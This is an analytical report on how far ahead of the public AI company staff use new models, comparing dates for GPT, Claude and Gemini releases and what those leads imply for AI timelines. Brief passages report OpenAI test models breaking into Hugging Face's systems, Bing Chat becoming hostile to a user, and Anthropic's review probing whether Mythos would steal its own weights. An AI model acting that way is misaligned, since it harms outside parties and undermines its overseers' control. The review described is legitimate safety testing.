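# How far ahead of the public AI company staff see new models, and what that tells them about AI timelines

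## From training run to public release: the stages and three meanings of "lead"

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their employees test and work with each new model before the public can, sometimes for a few weeks and sometimes for more than half a year. An insider is an employee who has access to unreleased models or their test results. Insiders tend to expect very powerful AI soon. A common argument is that they expect it sooner than other people do because they have seen what others have not, so everyone else should move their own forecasts towards the insiders' dates.

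Those dates come from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. A timeline is usually a probability distribution, but people often quote only its median. For example, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a median of about four years until the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines that milestone as the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The post's author would shorten the four years to perhaps 1.3 if it turned out that Anthropic's models really made its staff work four times as fast. The author doubts that they do, but an Anthropic engineer is much better placed to check.

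Company forecasts run earlier than most others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The forecasts were 2026–2027 for Anthropic, before 2029 for OpenAI and 2030 for Google DeepMind, compared with 2028 to 2043 for the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Two scientists are a small sample, and their forecasts dated from 2023, but the same contrast appears in other sources. A San Francisco journalist wrote in the Oman Observer of meeting engineers every week who think world-shaking change is imminent. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Fortune (2025), over three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

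Fortune also quoted a commercial explanation from Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who said businesses "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Selection may also contribute, since people who expect AI to arrive soon have more reason to take a job building it. Of these explanations, only early access to models gives outsiders a reason to defer to staff, and the strength of that reason depends on how long staff have the models before the public does and what they can learn from them.

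### The stages of a model's life

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model spends weeks or months learning to predict text from a very large body of data. Engineers save copies along the way, known as checkpoints, and can test any of them while the run continues. At this point, staff mostly learn roughly where the model's capabilities are heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes "early indications" during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Those signs worried Anthropic enough that it changed its procedures before most employees had used the model.

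A freshly pretrained model only continues text, though, and is hard to use. A commenter on a 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, recalled that OpenAI gave the pretrained version of GPT-4 to outside researchers quite freely, but that most of them didn't care because it was so much less useful than the finished model.

In post-training, the company turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It trains the model on examples of good behaviour and on people's preferences, and increasingly has it learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This trial and error produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and capability has improved faster since they appeared. So staff can probably learn less about the final product from a checkpoint at the end of pretraining than they could at the time of GPT-4.

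Meanwhile, staff run checkpoints through benchmarks, which are scored sets of standard problems, and through safety evaluations. Some of these tests use a "helpful only" version without safeguards to show what the model can do when it refuses nothing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems once employees had it.

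The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for real work. Staff learn things that benchmarks measure badly, such as whether the model can handle a messy project for a day, how often they have to redo its work, and how much faster they get. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic described wide internal use of the model "during the later stages of its development". The stages therefore overlap, since staff were using the model before Anthropic had finished making it.

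At the limited release, a company gives chosen partners or testers access, so staff are no longer the only people who see the model before the public does. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. It also gave the model to government bodies and other groups for testing.

The company then normally announces the model and publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and safety assessment. General availability, when anyone can pay to use the model, usually comes at about the same time. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided against general availability, the first time it had issued a card for a model without making it generally available.

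### Where the clock starts and stops

For Mythos Preview, then, the lead is six weeks if measured from internal deployment to the system card. It has no end date if measured to general availability, and it is longer by an unknown amount if measured from the first promising checkpoint. The lead for other models also depends on the definition. Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, another Redwood Research post, gives about seven months for GPT-4, but it counts from the end of pretraining, when OpenAI's staff had a text predictor and not yet a product. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's six weeks, which start at internal deployment.

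Start dates like 24 February are also rarely available. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for companies to report on the models they use internally.

Even after general release, the public may not get a model's full capabilities. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and route it to an older model, Opus 4.8. On such tasks Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, which lacks these safeguards, scores far higher. *Model access for third-parties* points out that price, rate limits and the lack of fine-tuning (further training on a user's own task) can also limit what outsiders can do with a model. Some models never reach the public in any form. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one that appears more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic plans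 to keep for itself.

### Access, frontier and information

AI companies' lead over the public can mean three things. The access lead is the time between when staff start using a model and when it becomes generally available. The frontier lead is the time between when a company reaches a capability internally and when the public can get that capability from any company. The information lead is the time between when insiders learn a fact about capabilities and when the public learns it, with or without access to the model.

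Suppose staff at one company start using a new model on 1 January and see its test results the same day. The company publishes those results in mid-February. A rival starts selling an equally capable model on 1 April, and the first company releases the new model on 1 June. The access lead is five months, the frontier lead is three months and the information lead is six weeks.

In this example, someone forecasting AGI on 1 March needs to know that the hidden model exists and what it can do, but doesn't need to use it. They have known both for two weeks. The information lead therefore bears most directly on timelines, although people usually quote the access lead. The exception is knowledge that comes from using the model and isn't in a system card, such as how much the model speeds up research. That knowledge may stay inside the company until the public can try the model too.

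Some inside information may never become public. METR, an outside evaluator, studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An information lead can therefore outlast any access lead, and its length varies by fact, from six weeks for a benchmark score to perhaps years for a training method.

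Insiders don't see everything either. Buck estimates that all the inside knowledge at one company is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, but notes that, apart from gossip, staff have to wait for news of rival companies much as outsiders do. Companies also limit what staff on one project can learn about others. Buck reckons that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive, which still leaves a fair amount the employee doesn't know. In the invented case, the first company's staff might not have known in January that a rival was three months from selling an equal model.

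### Turning months into capability

The significance of a lead in months depends on how much AI improves in a month. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a rough conversion. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, with harder benchmarks being more informative about the strongest models. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

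The best score at any time has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. For models without that training the rate was 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points also matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (by the time a human expert needs) that a model completes about half the time. Those three figures are enough to convert a lead:

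| Length of lead | ECI points at 14 a year | ECI points at 6 a year | Growth in time horizon at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| 5 months | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 times |

Three months of progress is therefore slightly more than the gain from GPT-5.2 (153.3) to GPT-5.4 (156.5), which regular users might notice but which hardly changes anyone's view of the future. Seven months is a much larger gain, about the same as from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025).

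The index is imprecise at the scale of a few months' progress. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 154.6 to 158.4, which is about as wide as three months of progress. Predictions from the trend line are even less precise. For a new leading model on 9 June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9. An outsider could have used the trend line to place an unreleased model somewhere in that range, while an insider could have said where in the range it fell.

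New models sometimes score well above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Epoch's trend line was at about 168 that week. Six points is five months of progress at the usual rate, and Anthropic's staff presumably had a good idea of the gap before anyone else.

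A lead in points can also be converted back into time. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read Model 2's 1.5-point lead on Anthropic's own version of the index as about a month of progress. He thought this was too low, because Model 2 showed a much bigger jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guessed that the company had not bothered to give an internal tool a full set of general skills. If he is right, an average over many benchmarks can understate a lead in AI research, the skill that many timelines depend on. The average can also overstate a lead, because companies can train towards the benchmarks.

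### Why a month is not a fixed amount

When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. At the older rate of 6 points a year, a seven-month lead equaled 3.5 points, about what a three-month lead equals now. The lead in months could therefore have shrunk by more than half since 2023 while insiders still saw just as far ahead in capability.

The rate also differs between companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), compared with 1.4 times across all developers. For an Anthropic employee, three months in 2026 may therefore bring as much progress as nearly six did before. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, nostalgebraist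 (2024) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about two times, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. On that reading, Anthropic may have got the gains from reasoning training later, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. The cause matters for whether the pace will keep rising, but it doesn't affect the conversion, because a faster company makes more progress each month whatever the reason.

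If progress kept accelerating, the same lead in months would mean a larger gap in capability. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which AI multiplies the speed of software research. In June 2028, the newest internal models multiply it by 2.8, and models three months older by about 2. By February 2029, the multipliers are 84 and 9. These projections come from a single forecasting model, and according to the post they probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

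## Dates for OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publishes a release date for every model, but it has rarely said when it finished training one or when its staff began using it. GPT-4 is the main exception. For most other models, those earlier dates have to come from press reports, executives' remarks or indirect evidence such as the last date covered by the training data. In the table, official dates come from OpenAI or its executives, reported dates come from journalists or unnamed sources, and inferred dates are worked out from other facts about the model.

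| Model | End of pretraining | First dated use or result | Release (all official) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (official) | August 2022 (official) | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
| GPT-4 image input | 2022 (official) | unknown | 25 September 2023 | almost 9 months or more |
| o1-preview | unknown | November 2023, as Q* (reported) | 12 September 2024 | almost 10 months, for the method |
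| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 (reported) | unknown | 27 February 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| o3 | unknown | 20 December 2024 (official) | 16 April 2025 | 117 days or more |
| GPT-5 | unknown | 23 July 2025 (official) | 7 August 2025 | 15 days or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 March 2026 (reported) | unknown | 23 April 2026 | 30 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unknown | 26 June 2026 (official) | 9 July 2026 | 13 days or more |
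| GPT-6 Astra | May to July 2026 (inferred) | 1 August 2026 (official) | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | 33 to 126 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | unknown | unknown | 17 November 2026 | unknown |

The gaps start at different kinds of events, such as the end of pretraining for GPT-4, a public announcement for o3 and a podcast for GPT-5. "Or more" in the table means that staff had the model for an unknown time before the first dated sign of it.

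### GPT-4: six months, seven or eight?

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, six and a half to seven and a half months later, depending on the day in August.

OpenAI has nevertheless described this period as both six and eight months long. It says it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. That is slightly longer than the time between the end of training and the launch, so OpenAI either counted August and March as whole months or included work on checkpoints from before training ended.

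The six months cover only fine-tuning. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said that OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pretraining, to make it safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). Since fine-tuning is also training, "finished training" in the system card must mean the end of pretraining.

People sometimes confuse another six-month period with these. OpenAI had hired forecasters to predict how launching GPT-4 would affect competition between AI companies, and they thought that a *further* six-month delay would slow the race. Thompson (2023), a commentator who keeps a public record of model releases, mistook this for a plan to hold GPT-4 until September 2023. The forecasters had only assessed the delay as an option, and OpenAI didn't take it.

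In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled that staff were talking to GPT-4 in the first week after it finished training. He said that it gave sensible answers to almost any question and that it was immediately obvious the model would change the world. A freshly pretrained model is hard to use, but OpenAI's staff evidently still recognized what GPT-4 could do. August 2022 is therefore a fair start for the access lead as well, at least for the people who were using the model that week.

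### Could OpenAI have released GPT-4 in 2022?

Brockman described a "six-month delay" between completing GPT-4 and launching it. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it used the older GPT-3.5 because, by his account, it wanted to test its servers on the weaker model first. This makes GPT-4 sound like a finished product that OpenAI was holding back.

That reading has some merit. The first ChatGPT was also unpolished. Users could easily get round its safeguards, and it tended to stick to its mistakes when they corrected it. OpenAI could probably have brought GPT-4 to the same standard by November.

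The best evidence on the other side is Bing Chat, which Microsoft opened to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023 and confirmed five weeks later was running on GPT-4. The chatbot became hostile in long conversations, and it told one user who had corrected it that he had not been a good user. If a GPT-4 product still behaved like this in February, a well-behaved one is unlikely to have existed the previous autumn. GPT-3.5 may have had similar faults, but it was too weak to argue at length, so a rough version of it was safer to release than a rough version of GPT-4. OpenAI also reported in the GPT-4 system card that its testers had found increased risks in early versions of the model, including in finding websites that sell illegal goods and in planning attacks.

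The dispute is partly about what "releasable" means. A company willing to put up with Bing's behaviour could have released GPT-4 in 2022, and Microsoft came close to doing so. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version on some Bing users in India in 2022, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. But the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 didn't exist that early. Lowe told Kahn that it was refined partly with feedback from ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

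Staff could see in August what the model could do, but the public could not until February or March. For someone forecasting AI progress, that gap matters more than whether the model was fit to sell.

### Outsiders who saw GPT-4 early

In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it, eventually using more than 50. They included the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, and the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. Bill Gates watched a demonstration in September. Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, and Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, also had access before the launch. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* describes tests that Microsoft researchers ran on the model before its launch.

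Some businesses also had early access to GPT-4. Thompson complained that "friends" of OpenAI got it in August 2022, including the payments company Stripe, where Brockman used to work. Stripe was certainly an early customer, but Thompson offers no evidence for the August date.

So by the end of 2022, a fair number of investors, academics and founders outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4. Most of them had promised not to talk about it.

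The public waited much longer for GPT-4's image input. At launch, OpenAI offered it only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, training of the version with vision also finished in 2022. Most users got it on 25 September 2023, at least about nine months later, and perhaps thirteen. This is the longest documented gap for a finished OpenAI model.

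### From Q* to o1 and o3

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. With enough computing power, the system could solve some school-level mathematics problems. This was notable because language models were then poor at problems with a single right answer. Reuters had not seen the letter, and OpenAI didn't explain the method. The project, later called Strawberry, led to o1-preview, the first reasoning model the public could use, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024.

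The gap is almost ten months, but in November 2023 staff had only evidence that a training method worked on easy problems, and they still had to find out how far it would go. That evidence might be more useful to a forecaster than early access to any single product, because the people who saw it had a chance to expect the faster progress that reasoning models brought. Outsiders heard the rumour almost immediately, but they had no good way to tell it apart from the many rumours about OpenAI that came to nothing.

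OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later it announced o3, with test results far above o1's, and invited safety researchers to apply for access. From 2 February 2025, subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan could use Deep Research, a tool that ran on a version of o3 adapted for searching the web. OpenAI released o3 itself to the public on 16 April.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April also differed from the version it had announced in December. The clearest comparison comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured the December version at 75.7% within its normal cost limit and at 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI told the foundation that this was a different model, tuned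 for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one tested in December. Unlike the released model, the December model had also trained on some of the foundation's public practice puzzles.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, showed a similar drop. OpenAI claimed over 25% in December, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model, though on a somewhat different set of problems.

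The four months between o3's announcement and release therefore understate the frontier lead. No generally available model matched its 87.5% on ARC-AGI until about December 2025, almost a year after the announcement. The announced result cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, so OpenAI's staff could hardly have used that capability in their daily work. They could still learn from it where ordinary models would be in a year, and in this case so could everyone else, because OpenAI published it.

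### GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.6

GPT-4.5 is the last OpenAI model with a reported gap of more than four months between the end of training and release. The Verge reported in October 2024 that researchers had held a party in September to celebrate finishing training a model called Orion, and that OpenAI planned to release it by December. Altman dismissed the story as fake news. In February 2025 he confirmed that GPT-4.5 was Orion, and OpenAI released it on 27 February. If The Verge's source was right about the party, staff had at least the pretrained model for five to six months before release.

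OpenAI staff who saw GPT-4.5 early had less to be excited about than in 2022. The model was very large and expensive to run, and it did worse on mathematics and coding than the smaller reasoning models OpenAI was already selling. Seeing a model like that well before the public gives a forecaster little useful information beyond evidence that pretraining alone was giving smaller returns.

There is no good start date for staff access to GPT-5. Altman said on a podcast published on 23 July 2025 that he had given the model a question he couldn't answer and that it had answered perfectly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so he had access at least 15 days before release, and presumably much longer.

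The precise start date for GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, comes from a poor source. Autokaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* reports that pretraining ended on 24 March 2026 at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. The article credits "AI research trackers" and an analysis site, and it calls the model GPT-6, which turned out to be wrong. The 24th may be the day the news got out rather than the day pretraining ended. The month is better supported, because Brockman publicly described Spud as a new pretrained base on 2 April, so pretraining was done or nearly done by then.

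OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 30 days after the reported date. Autokaam had expected a launch in May or June. Fine-tuning GPT-4 took about six months, so OpenAI probably did much of the post-training work for GPT-5.5 in advance, on checkpoints or smaller models, rather than fitting it all into 30 days. Brockman also said that Spud contained perhaps two years of research. Staff who worked on those ideas would have known about some of them long before they could test Spud itself.

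OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and released it on 9 July, with a government restriction on the model in between. Staff had the model before the announcement, so their lead over the public was longer than these 13 days.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not said when it finished pretraining Astra. One public timeline has the run starting in about January 2026 and ending in about July, but both dates are estimates. The January date is based partly on Altman's remark on 12 March that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. If the reports about Spud (GPT-5.5) are right, it was then in its last two weeks of pretraining at the same site, so Altman could just as well have meant that model.

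The model's knowledge cutoff and early results are better evidence of when pretraining ended. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, the last day covered by the training data, so OpenAI was still training the model on new text after April. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to open mathematics problems and credited them to an internal version of Astra. By then the model must have been through much of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Pretraining therefore ended between May and July. The end of July looks too late, because it would leave almost no time for the reinforcement learning and the mathematics.

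In the same timeline, OpenAI paused Astra's reinforcement learning on 14 August and resumed it on 28 August. The pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own accounts don't support these dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models as having already happened. A pause that began on 14 August would still have had ten days left.

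The timeline seems to have merged two separate stoppages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause after the incident, which covered some of Astra's training, and a separate, longer hold on larger runs meant for future versions of Astra. The run that restarted on 28 August was one of these larger runs. It restarted six days before Astra's release, so it can hardly have contributed to the released model.

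Astra's own abilities caused a second delay. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It announced this the next morning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

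These delays lengthened the access lead but made it less useful, since many staff could do less with the model than usual for part of August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that each Astra model had to pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before it became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It gives no date for either. Brockman said in his interview with Stratechery that Astra was already changing how people worked inside OpenAI. Staff had found, for example, that many of the written instructions they had built up for earlier models made Astra perform worse.

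OpenAI published the system card and released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The 3 September release came 33 days after the mathematics results and 126 days after the earliest date pretraining could have ended.

OpenAI's staff had a much shorter lead on at least one important fact. The public learned that Astra might have critical cyber capability the morning after OpenAI reached that conclusion, four weeks before anyone could buy the model. Staff had seen the test results coming in for only a few days.

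### GPT-6.2 and the missing start dates

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Both reached ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's developer interface at the same time (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), whereas GPT-6 Astra was released in phases. OpenAI said at the launch that many employees used Sol as their default model (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*). Sol would have taken some time to become their default, but OpenAI didn't say how long staff had been using it.

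The knowledge cutoff helps little here. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026, 18 days after the first Astra's, although the model was released 75 days after the first Astra. Perhaps OpenAI built both on nearly the same pretrained model and spent the extra time on reinforcement learning, possibly in the run that restarted in August, but it hasn't said so.

A data cutoff generally gives only an upper limit on the time since pretraining, and often a loose one. GPT-4's data mostly stopped in September 2021, about eleven months before its training ended. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* lists data up to October 2023 for a model released in May 2024, a gap of about seven months. GPT-4.5 had the same cutoff but came out nine months after GPT-4o, a gap of about 16 months. The gap was about ten months for GPT-5, four for Astra and six for GPT-6.2. The gaps appear to be shrinking,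 but they vary too much to support conclusions about a difference of a few weeks.

### Shorter tests

The time OpenAI allows for safety testing is better documented than how long its staff have a model before release, and it fell sharply after GPT-4. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had run the main safety tests for GPT-4o in one week to meet its launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing time had fallen from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

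Both sides may be right. Automated tests can cover in a day what took a team weeks in 2022, but they are better at measuring known dangers than at finding new ones. Either way, shorter testing removes one of the main reasons for the long wait between GPT-4's training and release.

A short test period also means that early testers may be judging an unfinished model. Some people with early access to GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks complete too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away bad reviews, but its explanation is plausible when a model keeps changing until the week of its launch. Staff can have the same problem, since the checkpoint they try in the first week may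 be noticeably worse than the released product.

OpenAI took more time again with Astra, delaying parts of the development and the release by several weeks to build and test safeguards. Altman told Axios (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace "from here on". GPT-6.2 followed Astra after eleven weeks, so any slowdown isn't obvious yet.

### Has the lead become shorter?

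The gap between the end of pretraining and public release has probably shrunk. It was about seven months for GPT-4, five to six for GPT-4.5 and one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's frequent releases are further evidence of this. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the company released a new numbered model about every 58 days on average, not counting the smaller GPT-6.1 models. A company that releases this often has little reason to hold back a finished model for half a year, because its successor would be ready before then.

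However, two of those three figures rest on unnamed sources, and Astra may not fit the pattern. Its gap was between five and eighteen weeks, or 1.3 to 4.8 ECI points at the current rate of progress. GPT-4's gap was longer, but progress was slower then, so it came to about 3.5 points. If Astra's pretraining ended in May, OpenAI's staff were further ahead of the public in capability in 2026 than they had been with GPT-4, though for a shorter time.

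Differences in how the dates became public also make the decline look steeper than it was. OpenAI disclosed when GPT-4's training ended, so the gap for that model covers the whole period. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, the earliest dated evidence is a podcast or an announcement, which companies tend to arrange just before a launch. The gaps of 15 and 13 days therefore reflect the timing of OpenAI's publicity more than when its staff got access, and they aren't comparable with GPT-4's seven months.

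The series omits models that OpenAI never releases, because they have no release date to count back from. Forlini reported that an unreleased, unnamed model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Some staff presumably learned a lot from that model.

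## Dates for Claude and Gemini models

Anthropic has given the exact date when staff started using one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Google hasn't given such a date for any Gemini model. Most of the gaps in this table are therefore limits worked out from other dates, labeled as in the OpenAI table. "Or less" marks a gap counted from the earliest date pretraining could have ended.

| Model | End of pretraining | First dated use or result | Release (official unless marked) | Gap |
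|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (first version) | spring 2022 (official) or summer 2022 (reported) | unknown | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 12.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 or later (inferred) | unknown | 20 June 2024 | 80 days or less |
| Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | 24 February 2026 (official) | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | unknown | unknown | 9 June 2026 | unknown |
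| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 or later (inferred) | unknown | 1 September 2026 | 92 days or less |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | unknown | unknown | 9 November 2026 | unknown |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | after 10 May 2023 (inferred) | 6 December 2023 (official) | 8 February 2024 | 64 to 274 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 or later (inferred) | March 2025, anonymously (reported) | 25 March 2025 | 83 days or less |
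| Gemini 3 Pro | unknown | October 2025, anonymously (reported) | 18 November 2025 | 18 days or more |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | unknown | 28 October 2026 (reported) | by 28 October 2026, to selected users (reported) | unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon | unknown | unknown | 18 November 2026 (reported) | unknown |

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). TIME magazine reported in 2024 that training finished in the summer of 2022. Anthropic released the model on 14 March 2023, so staff had it for at least six and a half months before then, and perhaps a year. At release, customers had to request access. Anthropic's public chat site opened only in July 2023, although some partners' apps offered Claude sooner.

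Anthropic says it held Claude back because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It used the model for safety research instead, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. TIME also mentioned that Anthropic needed to do more internal safety testing and wanted to avoid starting a race. Anthropic published its explanation only a few days before the launch, when ChatGPT had already started the race, so outsiders can't check how much each reason mattered in 2022. But the delay did happen, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot because of it.

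In the last few months before the launch, people outside Anthropic also used Claude, through a closed trial with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo.

The frontier lead was also shorter than the access lead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and if it was roughly as good as the 2022 Claude, the public got a model that capable three to nine months after Anthropic did. By then OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4, which it later released on the same day as Claude. So Anthropic's staff were behind OpenAI's for much of the time they were ahead of the public, and they probably didn't know by how much.

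### When did Anthropic train Sonnet?

In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned in passing that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. People then cited his remark in an argument about whether companies were keeping models to themselves for longer.

The forum post *The Game Board has been Flipped* (January 2025) had referred to a "trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment". A commenter doubted that any such trend existed and used Amodei's remark to estimate how long Anthropic had kept Sonnet internal. The difficulty is that Anthropic released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. These dates were about seven and three months before the essay. Subtracting them from Amodei's 9 to 12 months gives:

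| Version | If trained 9 months earlier | If trained 12 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| October 2024 | 6 months | 9 months |

These four numbers are the ends of two ranges, two to five months and six to nine months. The commenter didn't know whether Amodei was counting from the end of pretraining or the end of post-training. GPT-4's seven months seems slow compared with most of the Sonnet estimates if he meant pretraining, and probably fast if he meant post-training.

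Anthropic lists April 2024 as the training data cutoff for both versions, so pretraining can't have ended much before then. Amodei may have meant that training ran from about January to April, which would fit both his remark and the cutoff. In that case, the June version came out at most 80 days after pretraining ended, and more likely about two months after.

The larger estimates for the October version overstate how early staff had access to its abilities. Since it has the same data cutoff as the June version, it was probably the same pretrained model with more post-training. The extra post-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 33% to 49%. Staff in April had the pretrained model but not the October version's abilities, and the public had the June version for the last four months before the October release.

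Two months is much shorter than GPT-4's gap, which supports the commenter's doubts about a trend towards longer internal use. But this evidence comes from only one model, which isn't Anthropic's largest.

### Mythos Preview: 42 days from staff to partners

The dates for Mythos Preview are much better. Anthropic had previously let staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training showed that it was ready. This time it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small testing group could use the model. Anthropic also kept the model out of Claude Code (its coding tool) and other software in which the model acts by itself during the review.

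A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders then reviewed the findings and lifted the block. Anthropic reported in its system card that the model became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. So a few people had used it at least a day earlier.

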